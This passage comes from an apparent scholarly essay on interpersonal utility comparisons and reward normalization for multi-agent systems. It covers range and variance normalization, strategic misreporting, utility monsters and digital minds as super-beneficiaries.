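$$U=\frac{t}{100}\log c+\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{100}\Bigr)\log e \qquad\qquad V=\log c+\Bigl(\frac{100}{t}-1\Bigr)\log e$$

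*V* is *U* divided by *t*/100, so the two functions rank combinations of comfort and excitement identically at any given age. But suppose the person has 20 units of comfort and 10 of excitement at both 25 and 50. With natural logarithms, *U* rises from 2.48 to 2.65 between those ages, while *V* falls from 9.90 to 5.30. We cannot tell from either change whether the person would rather be older, because the person's preferences depend on age but do not rank ages. Harsanyi's function likewise contains a separate ranking for each set of causes.

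Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser, because he values contributions to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Each can explain why the other disagrees, but the explanation gives neither a reason to change their mind.

Greaves and Lederman agree that fully informed and rational people could still have different extended preferences, unless "rational" already includes a view about which lives are better. Someone would then have to combine these preferences into one ranking. In a companion paper, they show that this leads to a problem like Arrow's, and they recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives to avoid it.

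They also argue that the approach leads to one of three unattractive results. It may contradict people's preferences about their own lives, for example if the combined ranking put Laurence eating meat above Laurence eating fish. It may leave many lives incomparable. If we count only the extended preferences that everyone shares, for example, we cannot compare the academic's life with the adviser's. Or it may make the link between preferences and well-being holistic and ungrounded, which they regard as deeply unattractive.

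### Counting noticeable differences

We could look for a natural unit of utility within each person instead of asking people to imagine other lives. Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and Yew-Kwang Ng in 1975 explored using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as that unit.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* explains why using the smallest noticeable change as a unit would restrict the choice of utility scale. Suppose somebody notices a change in the amount of sugar in a drink only if it is at least 10%. They can't tell 10 grams from 10.6, or 10.6 from 11.2, but they can tell 10 from 11.2. The standard theory ignores such limits by assuming that indifference is transitive. If we instead require utility to rise by one for each noticeable step, we can no longer multiply one person's utilities by ten, and the scale is almost unique. We can then compare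 people's gains by counting steps.

According to Weber's law, which dates from 1834, the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the starting amount. If somebody notices changes of a fraction *w*, the number of steps between 10 and 20 grams is

$$\frac{\ln(20/10)}{\ln(1+w)}$$

Doubling the amount of sugar takes about 7.3 just-noticeable steps for a person who notices changes of 10% and 3.8 for one who needs 20%. Counting steps would therefore make the same extra sugar worth almost twice as much to the person with the sharper palate.

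But the ability to distinguish many grades of sweetness does not show that someone enjoys sweetness more. A trained taster who can tell forty wines apart might care little which one is served, while a patient who can distinguish only five degrees of pain might care enormously about moving from one to the next. Counting noticeable steps gives us a measurable unit, but we still need a reason to count every step equally. The Brahmin could even have accepted this method if he believed that he had ten times as many noticeable steps.

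### Comparisons as ethical judgements

If neither preferences nor perception fixes a unit, one can accept Robbins's diagnosis and make the ethical judgement openly. The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1991 that interpersonal comparisons can express ethical choices, including choices about how many people of each kind there should be. On this view, saying that one person gains more than another loses is a claim about how a decision-maker ought to trade off their interests.

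John Broome suggested in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that when we say two improvements are equally large, we may mean only that they count equally in determining which outcome is better overall. This gives comparisons a clear meaning, but if "gains more" means "counts for more", a planner cannot defend favouring agent 1 on the ground that agent 1 gains more. A planner who makes such a comparison in one case must still use the same exchange rate in others.

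Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, thinks we clearly can compare people's well-being, so he rejects ordinalism, the view that all our information about well-being comes from preferences. Other theories of well-being can use more information. Greaves and Lederman point out that similarities between people's brain states could support comparisons if well-being consists of pleasurable experiences, and that people's circumstances could support them if it consists of goods such as friendship and understanding. But anyone who uses these grounds must first defend the theory behind them, and two people who accept different theories may get different exchange rates from the same facts.

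Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't require interpersonal comparisons. He treats the weights as dimensional constants, which carry units, instead of as pure numbers. A welfare weight could then convert one agent's well-being into social value, as a price converts a quantity of food into money. To total a shopping bill, we multiply kilograms of apples by a price per kilogram and litres of milk by a price per litre, then add the results. We don't need to decide whether a kilogram is more than a litre. If we record the apples in grams, the price per unit falls by a factor of 1,000 and the bill stays the same.

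A weighted sum can make sense without a common unit of well-being, but somebody still has to decide how much social value a unit of each agent's well-being contributes, much as a shop has to set its prices. Anonymity doesn't help set these weights, because without a common unit, exchanging two agents' levels of well-being makes no more sense than exchanging a kilogram with a litre.

Whether Nebel's weighted sum avoids interpersonal comparisons depends partly on what counts as one. The sum doesn't compare well-being, but it compares how much each agent's gain adds to social value. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) makes a similar distinction, arguing that the claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but that current social choice theory supports a broader version.

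### Using a range of weights

We may be able to rank some outcomes by total welfare without knowing exactly how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Sen made this point in 1970 with the example of Nero, who enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can conclude that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare as long as we rule out the extreme weights at which Nero's pleasure would outweigh all the victims' losses.

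Under what Sen called partial comparability, the decision-maker specifies a range of admissible weights on the agents' utilities. One outcome ranks above another if its weighted total is higher for all weights in the range. If the order of the totals depends on which admissible weights are used, the outcomes remain unranked.

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much we can conclude from a range of relative weights. Suppose we are willing to say only that a unit of player 1's payoff is worth between 0.6 and 1.8 units of player 2's. The table gives the totals at both ends of this range and at equal weights.

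| Outcome | Payoffs | Total at 0.6 | Total at 1 | Total at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1.6 | −2 | −2.8 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | −3, 0 | −1.8 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 0, −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −3.2 | −4 | −5.6 |

Each total changes linearly with the weight, so if one outcome has a higher total than another at both ends of the range, it has a higher total everywhere in between. Mutual cooperation therefore ranks first and mutual defection last. The two outcomes in which one player exploits the other cannot be ranked against each other, because their order depends on whether player 1's unit is worth more or less than player 2's.

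If we allowed every positive weight, we could rank one outcome above another only if it made some agent better off and none worse off. Narrowing the range of weights lets us compare more pairs of outcomes, and a single weight lets us compare every pair. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), people who give player 2 less than twice player 1's weight can agree that (4, 1) is better without agreeing on the exact weight.

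The limits of the range need a justification too. Someone who doubts that a weight of 1 is defensible may also ask why 1.8 is admissible and 2.1 is not, even though a weight of 2.1 would make player 1's exploitation of player 2 the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A decision-maker who settles each unranked pair with a different weight can also leave everyone worse off, as with the shifting weights discussed earlier.

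### When a designer sets the units

A designer of artificial agents can decide what the units will be, which Robbins could not do for the Brahmin and the untouchable. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe each agent's utility function as "seen through the planner's eyes", and they take the planner's judgements as given. A designer who writes every reward function in a game can likewise declare that a point of reward counts the same for each agent. With the units fixed this way, their theorem selects the unweighted sum.

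If the designer instead declares that one point for player 2 is worth three points for player 1, the theorem selects the sum of the converted rewards, so choosing the units is the same as choosing the welfare weights.

A more natural unit drawn from inside the agents, such as the smallest difference an agent can notice, may also be a design choice. Suppose a program treats two returns as equal if they differ by less than 0.1. Measured in noticeable differences, a gain of 1 contains ten steps. If a programmer tightens the tolerance to 0.01, the same gain contains a hundred steps, and the agent's weight in the sum grows tenfold.

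Stipulating how agents' rewards compare is also less justified when the agents act for people. A company can set the same one-point penalty for a late delivery by either of its two robots, but that doesn't make lateness equally bad for the two customers who are waiting.

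## Normalization rules for setting each agent's scale

A designer who does not want to stipulate an exchange rate between agents can compute one from their utilities by applying the same rule to each. The designer measures how widely each agent's utilities spread over a list of options, divides them by that spread, and then sums the results across agents. This is equivalent to giving each agent a welfare weight of one over its spread.

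### Three rules and one game

Range normalization sets each agent's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. For agent *i* and option *x*, the normalized utility is

$$\hat u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}$$

Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by *a* and adding *b* doesn't change the normalized values, because *b* cancels and *a* multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with player 1's rewards multiplied by *k*, mutual cooperation therefore has the highest normalized total at every *k*, with 1.33 against 1 for one-sided exploitation and 0.67 for mutual defection.

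Variance normalization uses all the options on the list, not only the best and worst. If there are *m* options and $\bar u_i$ is agent *i*'s average utility over them, then

$$\hat u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\bar u_i}{\sigma_i}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{x}\bigl(u_i(x)-\bar u_i\bigr)^2}$$

The divisor $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so every agent ends up with a variance of 1.

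A third rule fixes the gap between the best option and the average:

$$\hat u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\bar u_i}{\max u_i-\bar u_i}$$

That gap is what the agent gains by choosing from the list itself instead of getting a random option. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord trace this rule to the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, who mentioned it to suggest that range normalization was arbitrary. Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1970, using a rule that sets the worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of all options add up to 1. In effect, Sen's rule fixes the gap between the average and the worst.

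In a Markov game, the options are joint policies and an agent's utility is its expected return. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) formulate range normalization this way for a single policy that must serve people with different reward functions, though they then combine rankings of policies instead of summing utilities. Finding the limits of an agent's range requires solving two planning problems, one to maximize its expected return over joint policies and one to minimize it.

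The Bach-or-Stravinsky game from Stastny and colleagues has four outcomes, with payoffs of (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0) twice. Player 1's utilities are 4, 2, 0 and 0, and player 2's are half those values in a different order, so player 1's spread is twice player 2's on all three measures. The ranges are 4 and 2, the standard deviations 1.66 and 0.83, and the gaps between best and average 2.5 and 1.25. Each rule therefore doubles player 2's reward relative to player 1's, and at that multiplier the two agreements have equal sums. Under range normalization, matching on B gives 1 + 0.5 and matching on S gives 0.5 + 1.

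### Options that nobody chooses

Now suppose the game has one more outcome, worth −4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Neither player would choose it, because it is the worst outcome for player 1 and no better than a mismatch for player 2. But it doubles player 1's range from 4 to 8. Player 1's normalized utility is still 1 for B, but it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for S. Player 2's normalized utilities are still 0.5 and 1. B still totals 1.5, but S now totals 1.75, so S wins. Player 1 cares as much as before about getting B instead of S, but the difference is now a quarter of its range instead of half.

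The extra outcome also changes the scales set by the other two rules, as do duplicate outcomes. Suppose the players can meet at either of two entrances to the Bach concert, listed as separate outcomes with the same payoffs. The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies player 2's reward relative to player 1's. S wins if the factor is above 2, and B wins if it is below 2.

| Options on the list | Range | Variance | Best minus average |
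|---|---|---|---|
| The four original outcomes | 2 (tie) | 2 (tie) | 2 (tie) |
| The original four and (−4, 0) | 4 (S wins) | 3.32 (S wins) | 2.57 (S wins) |
| The original four and a second copy of B | 2 (tie) | 2.39 (S wins) | 1.67 (B wins) |
| The original four and a second copy of S | 2 (tie) | 1.67 (B wins) | 2.40 (S wins) |

Duplicating an option doesn't affect range normalization, because the best and worst options stay the same. Under variance normalization, a second copy of B lowers player 1's weight, because it adds another extreme value to player 1's list and so raises the standard deviation. Under the third rule, the same copy raises player 1's weight, because it raises player 1's average and brings it closer to the best option. The LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes "cloning indifference" among its tests for such rules.

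Duplicates are hard to avoid in a Markov game because policies that differ only in what an agent would do in situations that never arise produce the same returns. A variance calculated over all deterministic joint policies therefore gives more weight to an outcome when reaching it leaves more of the game unvisited.

A designer could try to limit the distortion by normalizing only over Pareto-efficient outcomes, which would exclude (−4, 0). B and S would then tie at 1 each. But an efficient outcome can also distort the scale. If the players could reach (5, −3), player 1's range over the efficient outcomes would be 3 and player 2's would be 5. B would then total 1.47, while S and the new outcome would total 1 each. Adding (5, −3) would therefore break the tie in favour of B, even though (5, −3) itself scores well below B.

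Another solution is to fix the reference points in advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a general form of the 0–1 proposal, in which a "good" option gets 1 and a "bad" option gets 0, although these are usually the best and worst options. If the designer always used a mismatch as the bad option, adding (−4, 0) would not break the tie. But the designer would then need a reason to treat the distance between the two reference points as equally important for every agent, and the rule was supposed to supply that comparison.

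### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of range-normalized utilities. For preferences over gambles, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only ranking rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's version prevents the collective ranking of two options from depending on how strongly each agent prefers one to the other, and Dhillon and Mertens remove that restriction. Their reason, given in an opening quotation, is that we can't say one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x without looking at how both people compare x and y with other options.

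Like the product of gains, relative utilitarianism escapes Arrow's theorem by making every comparison depend on additional points, which here are each agent's best and worst options. The reversal caused by (−4, 0) is a direct result of this dependence.

Relative utilitarianism still satisfies a narrower form of independence. If every agent considers a new option equivalent to the same gamble over the existing ones, its utility lies within every agent's existing range, so adding it does not change how the others rank. For example, adding an option worth (3, 1.5), which both players value the same as a coin toss between B and S, would leave B and S tied. This condition does not cover the outcome (−4, 0), because player 1 considers it worse than any gamble over the original four.

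Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the same rule from anonymity, a weak independence condition and an axiom called Extended Pareto. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, report that Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo later found a counterexample to a result used in the 1998 version of her argument. Karni and Weymark regard it as an open question whether that axiomatization is correct.

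Karni and Weymark's own derivation starts from Harsanyi's theorem and measures the strength of a preference in probabilities. In the original game, player 1 is indifferent between S for certain and an even chance of B or a mismatch. Moving from B to S is therefore as bad for player 1 as a 50-percentage-point drop in the chance of its best outcome. Moving from S to B is as bad for player 2 by the same measure. When two agents have opposite preferences of equal strength over two options and everyone else is indifferent, Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires the options to tie. B and S therefore tie.

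By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective ranking is given by a weighted sum of the 0–1 utilities. If B and S tie, then 0.5$w_1$ = 0.5$w_2$, so the weights are equal. For larger groups, Karni and Weymark assume that each agent has a pair of gambles between which only that agent has a preference. Mixing one agent's pair with another's, and diluting the stronger preference, produces a conflict of equal strength between any two agents, so all the weights are equal.

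Karni and Weymark answer Mongin's objection that nothing in Harsanyi's framework could make the weights equal. But their axiom makes them equal only because Karni and Weymark already assume that equal differences in probability are equal gains for different people.

### Equal say and the case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that range normalization gives some parties too much influence. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts. This problem has the same mathematical form as weighing agents' utilities. They judge normalization rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories the person finds equally credible should have equal influence over decisions.

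The third rule fails this test in simple cases. Suppose one agent assigns a utility of 1 to nine of ten options and 0 to the last, while another assigns 1 to a single option and 0 to the other nine. The first agent's best option is 0.1 above its average and the second agent's is 0.9 above, so the rule gives the first agent nine times the second's weight, even though their utilities are mirror images. Range and variance normalization both weight the two agents equally, while Sen's rule makes the opposite mistake and gives the second agent more weight.

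Range normalization works poorly when some agents divide options into two groups. Suppose one agent gives five options a utility of 1 and five a utility of 0, while another gives one option 1, one option 0 and the other eight 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but the second agent is indifferent among the eight middle options, so most choices between two options matter less to it than to the first agent, or not at all. Variance normalization compensates by giving the second agent about 2.2 times the first agent's weight.

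Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalization makes a lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family.

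Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. The first treats an agent's utilities over *m* options as a point in *m*-dimensional space. An agent that gives every option the same utility has no influence on the choice, so we can measure an agent's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. The ordinary straight-line distance is $\sqrt m\,\sigma_i$, and making it equal for all agents makes their variances equal. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, it equals half the agent's range, so the same argument supports range normalization. They think straight-line distance is mathematically the best behaved, but they acknowledge that it isn't obviously the right choice.

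The second argument borrows from the theory of voting power. Suppose two options are nearly tied for first place, and an agent's utilities for them differ by *d*. A small increase in the agent's weight shifts the difference between the totals by an amount proportional to *d*, so the chance of changing the winner is also proportional to *d*. When the winner changes, the agent gains *d*, so its expected gain is proportional to *d*². The average of *d*² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected gain across agents means equalizing their variances. Equalizing only the chance of changing the winner gives a different rule, which equalizes the average size of *d*.

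This argument assumes that we know nothing about which options are likely to come first, but in a particular game we often know a lot. For example, the outcome (−4, 0) can never come first, because both players prefer B. Yet variance normalization counts player 1's strong dislike of that outcome as influence, and so gives player 1 less weight in the choice between B and S. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another participant in this research, was more cautious about its search for a principled rule, concluding that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

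Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not recommend calculating the variance separately for each decision. With only two options, all these rules give every agent that has a preference the same utility gap between the options, so summing the normalized utilities amounts to majority voting. The three agents in the earlier majority-cycle example would therefore choose in a cycle again.

Their alternative is to average each agent's spread over all the sets of options that might arise, weighted by how likely each set is. Suppose the two players are equally likely to face the original game or another game in which their ranges are 4 and 10. Their average ranges are then 4 and 6. In the original game, B totals 4/4 + 1/6 = 1.17 and S totals 2/4 + 2/6 = 0.83, so B wins. Player 2 counts for less here because it has more at stake in the other game. The scales no longer change from one decision to the next,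 which prevents cycles, but someone must specify which games the agents might face and how often. Adding a game to a benchmark could then change which outcome counts as best in all the others.

### An agent with little at stake

Normalizing separately for each decision gives an agent the same influence whether it has a lot to lose or almost nothing. For example, one joint policy might give agent 1 a hundred apples and agent 2 ninety-nine, while another gives agent 1 none and agent 2 a hundred. If these are the only options, all three rules produce a tie, although the first policy yields 199 apples and the second yields 100. If a third agent has the same returns as agent 2, the second policy wins, because two agents that gain one apple each outweigh one that loses a hundred.

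Agent 2 would have just as much influence if it stood to gain only a hundredth of an apple. If it gained nothing, its range would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so Alamdari and colleagues ignore agents that are indifferent between all policies. An agent's influence therefore drops from a full share to nothing when it goes from having a very slight preference to having none. This matters in simulations, where researchers estimate returns from a limited number of episodes. An indifferent agent's estimated returns will rarely be exactly equal, and normalization would stretch the random differences between them to fill the whole scale.

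Averaging over many decisions helps if agent 2 has more at stake in some of them, but not if it cares only mildly about everything, because normalization will scale up its mild preferences to match everyone else's. We cannot tell from the agents' choices whether this is a mistake.

### Reports that an agent can distort

A designer who writes the reward functions can read the utilities directly. If the agents belong to different people or companies, the designer may have to rely on what the owners report. Normalization prevents an owner from gaining by the simplest lie, multiplying all of their utilities by a thousand, but other lies can still work.

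In the game with the extra outcome, player 1 can restore the tie by reporting that (−4, 0) is worth 0 to it instead of −4. The lie is safe because nobody would choose that outcome. In the original game, player 1 can report that S is worth 1 instead of 2, and B then wins by 1.5 to 1.25 under range normalization.

Such lies can leave both players worse off. Suppose the original game also offers a compromise worth 3.2 to player 1 and 1.7 to player 2. With honest reports, the compromise wins with a normalized total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65. If player 1 alone reports that everything except B is worthless, B wins, and if player 2 alone does the same for S, S wins. If both do it, B and S tie at 1 and the compromise scores 0. A coin toss between B and S then gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, less than the compromise gives either of them.

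Exaggeration can have a larger effect under variance normalization than under range normalization. Suppose there are a hundred options and an agent reports that one is good and the other ninety-nine are equally bad. Variance normalization puts its favourite about 10 units above the others, while an honest agent whose utilities are evenly spaced has only about 3.4 units between its best and worst options. Range normalization sets the gap between best and worst to 1 for both agents.

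According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization that produces Pareto-efficient outcomes is immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it makes one party a dictator. This holds for any choice of spread.

### A true comparison or a fair procedure

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers an argument that the 0–1 scale truly compares well-being, without appealing to fairness. The argument assumes that a person's well-being consists entirely in the satisfaction of their preferences. Two people at the very bottom of their rankings have no preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. By similar reasoning, two people at the top must be equally well off. If each person's utilities have an upper and a lower limit, the 0–1 scale is then the only correct way to compare them.

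Hausman concludes that we should reject the theory because its comparisons are implausible. Someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off than someone with less imagination, since the same life sits lower on a scale that extends further up. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, describes two people who each have their most preferred option, one depressed and the other happy. The 0–1 rule must count them as equally well off. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's article, one commenter objected that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's.

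In a reply to Hausman, Ruth Weintraub disputes his claim that the 0–1 rule is the only way to compare satisfied preferences. She also argues that if unacceptable comparisons were enough to refute a theory of well-being, other plausible theories would fail too.

Even if Hausman's conditional argument succeeds, it does not support normalizing over the outcomes of one game. His scale covers everything a person has ever ranked, and he explicitly distinguishes it from a scale that runs from the worst feasible option to the best. The worst outcome of a game may be close to the top of a player's full ranking. The added outcome also counts against treating range normalization over feasible options as a measurement, because whether player 1 gains more from B than player 2 gains from S should not depend on whether an option that neither would choose is available.

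Karni and Weymark avoid these objections by defending the 0–1 scale as a normative judgement. They accept that it treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite Robbins in support. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise separate the claim that people's ranges are equal from two weaker claims. One is that fairness requires us to treat the ranges as equal even if they are not, so that a person with extremely strong preferences cannot dominate every decision. The other is that we can use a common scale to reach an equitable agreement even if there is no fact about how people's utilities compare. Range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates between the same two limits, can be understood in this last way.

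A procedure may be fair even if it depends on the available options. Schlag (2023) argues that context matters when combining preferences, and that Arrow's axioms are too restrictive because they exclude it. For example, how much player 1 concedes by accepting S may reasonably depend on what else could have happened. But the possibility of lying is a greater problem for a procedure than for a measurement, because a procedure that rewards exaggeration is unfair to those who report honestly.

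Treating normalization as a procedure also limits what a researcher can conclude from the total. A designer can accept a tie between B and S as a fair way to settle the players' disagreement without believing that the players gain equally. But if the scale does not measure how much each agent gains, the researcher can infer from a higher normalized total only that the joint policy did better under the procedure, not that the group is better off.

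## Agents with very large reward scales

If nothing limits the agents' reward scales, a joint policy that maximises the sum of their returns may serve one agent almost exclusively. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this possibility as an objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined "utility monsters" who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism would then seem to require that everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw" to maximise total utility.

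### When one agent outweighs the rest

Suppose that moving from outcome y to outcome x gives agent 1 a gain of *g* and costs the other agents *L* in total. If we multiply agent 1's rewards by *k*, x has the higher total when

$$k\,g>L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k>\frac{L}{g}$$

Ten delivery robots share a road network, and each loses one point for every minute its delivery is late. Giving robot 1 priority at junctions would save it one minute and delay each of the other nine by five minutes. The others' total loss *L* is 45 and robot 1's gain *g* is 1, so the threshold is 45. With equal scales, priority lowers the total by 44. If robot 1's programmer had recorded lateness in seconds, *k* would be 60, and priority would raise the total by 15. With ninety other robots, each delayed by five minutes, the threshold would be 450, and priority would lower the total even with *k* at 60.

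We can extend this argument to all joint policies. Let *D* be the difference between the highest and lowest combined returns that the other agents can get. Let *z* be agent 1's favourite joint policy and *x* the one that maximises the sum. The total is at least as high at *x* as at *z*, so whatever agent 1 gives up at *x*, multiplied by *k*, cannot exceed what the others gain:

$$k\,(z_1-x_1)\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z_1-x_1\le\frac{D}{k}$$

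Agent 1's shortfall from its best possible return therefore shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. If there are finitely many joint policies, then once *k* is large enough, the policy with the highest total gives agent 1 its best possible return, and the other agents' returns only break ties.

How quickly this happens depends on whether agent 1 gains less from each additional unit. Suppose ten agents divide 100 apples, and each agent's utility is the square root of the number it gets. With equal scales, the sum is highest when each gets ten. If we multiply agent 1's utility by *k*, the division with the highest sum gives it *k*² times as many apples as each of the others, which is 50 apples when *k* = 3 and about 92 when *k* = 10. If utility were proportional to apples, any *k* above 1 would give agent 1 all 100.

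### A larger gain or a smaller unit

A penalty of 60 points per minute for robot 1 could have two explanations. Robot 1 might be carrying blood to a hospital while the other robots carry catalogues, so that delaying it by a minute does 60 times as much harm. Or all ten might be carrying catalogues, and robot 1's programmer set the penalty per second instead of per minute. The recorded rewards and each robot's behaviour are the same in both cases.

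However, the right decision depends on what robot 1 is carrying. If it is carrying blood, a planner who divides its penalty by 60 will wrongly deny it priority. If it is carrying catalogues, a planner who leaves the penalty unchanged will make nine customers wait five minutes to save another customer one minute.

Reward data cannot show whether an agent's rewards are large because events matter more to it or because its rewards are recorded on a larger scale. If *v* is the real value of an event to the agent and *c* is the number of points recorded per unit of value, the recorded reward is *c* × *v*. A reward of 60 fits *c* = 1 and *v* = 60 as well as *c* = 60 and *v* = 1. More episodes would give a more precise estimate of the product without revealing either factor.

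A planner needs information beyond the rewards themselves, such as the programmer's notes or a list of what each robot is carrying. The same information would also reveal when a robot's reward scale is mistakenly small. For example, a robot whose lateness is recorded in hours loses only a sixtieth of a point per minute, so its delays barely affect the sum.

### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

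In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some artificial minds might really gain far more from resources than humans do. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe nine ways digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources.

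Digital minds might need less energy to live than humans do. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds might also think faster. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a humanlike digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

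Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure than humans do. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire could prevent one of our ancestors from having any more children, while no single meal mattered nearly as much. Engineers designing a digital mind would not have to copy that imbalance, so they might be able to give it stronger pleasures than ours.

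These arguments rely on quantities other than the agent's preferences, such as months of life or intensity of pleasure. They could therefore support a claim that one agent gains more than another, but only if we assume, for example, that a subjective year is worth as much to a fast mind as to a slow one.

Strong preferences are harder to establish. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a utility function has no fixed unit, and say that rules giving agents equal say, such as variance normalization, mostly rule out super-beneficiaries of this kind. But they think these rules ignore the emotions by which people judge how strongly they want something, and might give a thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. Powerful agents with good alternatives might also refuse to cooperate if they got no more weight than powerless ones. Setting weights by bargaining power would address that last problem, but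 Shulman and Bostrom think it comes too close to "might makes right".

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper gives little argument for superhumanly strong preferences. It also objects that the paper lists rapid reproduction as a path to super-beneficiaries, since a large population of digital minds is not evidence that any one of them uses resources more efficiently than a human. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but the distinction makes little difference when payoffs are summed, because a thousand agents with identical rewards affect the ranking of outcomes exactly as one agent with its rewards multiplied by a thousand would.

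The post's author also questions whether some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, and suspects that every conscious mind's best and worst experiences are equally intense, which would support a common scale. One commenter replied that we could imagine copying a human brain digitally and altering it step by step to intensify its experiences. The commenter added that one individual's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times. No rescaling could then align their worst, neutral and best experiences at once. The author conceded that this probably defeats the proposed common scale.

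Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, rather than super-beneficiaries getting everything. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds would create so much wealth. The post objects that the 90% figure needs more argument, and guesses that it depends on extra resources being worth less to people who already have plenty.

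Suppose we accept these figures, taking the human one as exactly 90%, and set each side's welfare at 0 if it gets no resources and 1 if it gets them all. The compromise gives humans 0.9 and digital minds 0.9999, a total of about 1.9, while giving everything to either side totals 1. If we multiply the digital minds' welfare by *k*, transferring the humans' share to them adds 0.0001*k* to the total and subtracts 0.9. The total is therefore higher with humans getting nothing once *k* is above 9,000.

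### Parfit's doubt and bounded utility

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine Nozick's utility monster, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone's we know. He thought a vast population could raise the same problem for utilitarianism and was much easier to imagine.

A utility monster does not need to be well off. Maximizing the sum of payoffs favors whoever gains most from extra resources, however well off they already are, so a being in misery could outweigh everyone else if resources relieved its misery efficiently enough.

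One way to develop Parfit's doubt is to say that well-being has an upper limit. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell finds this plausible for benefits to someone who starts at a neutral level. Giving the monster a longer life may not avoid the limit. It seems irrational to trade fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred more or immediate death, which suggests a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. If readers of Nozick picture a creature whose well-being is limited in this way, they are right to refuse the sacrifice, and utilitarianism implies the same.

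Harsanyi's theorem allows utilities to be bounded. Nebel noted this in response to a claim that every weighted sum allows utility monsters, because a large enough utility for one agent can always dominate the total. That claim requires assumptions beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as unbounded utilities. If an agent's utility is bounded, it can change the total by at most the agent's welfare weight times the range of its utility, and a large enough combined loss to others can outweigh that.

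We cannot compare the limits of agents' utilities just by knowing that each has one, because the limits depend on the units too. If agent 1's range is 60 times each other agent's, agent 1 can outweigh a full-range loss by up to 59 others. Bounded utility therefore rules out an agent that can outweigh any number of others, but we need an interpersonal comparison to rule out one that can outweigh nine.

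Chappell also argues that if one being's gain really is large enough, we should accept the utilitarian conclusion. Following Parfit, he thinks the badness of suffering has no plausible limit, so he imagines an unkillable being in constant agony. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, he thinks the being should plausibly get all of them. He admits the case is less clear if people must give up what they already have and die as a result, but he still considers the utilitarian verdict defensible.

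On his account, Nozick's example is persuasive partly because many people think benefits matter more to those who are worse off. Nozick's monster may already be doing well, while the suffering being is worse off than anyone.

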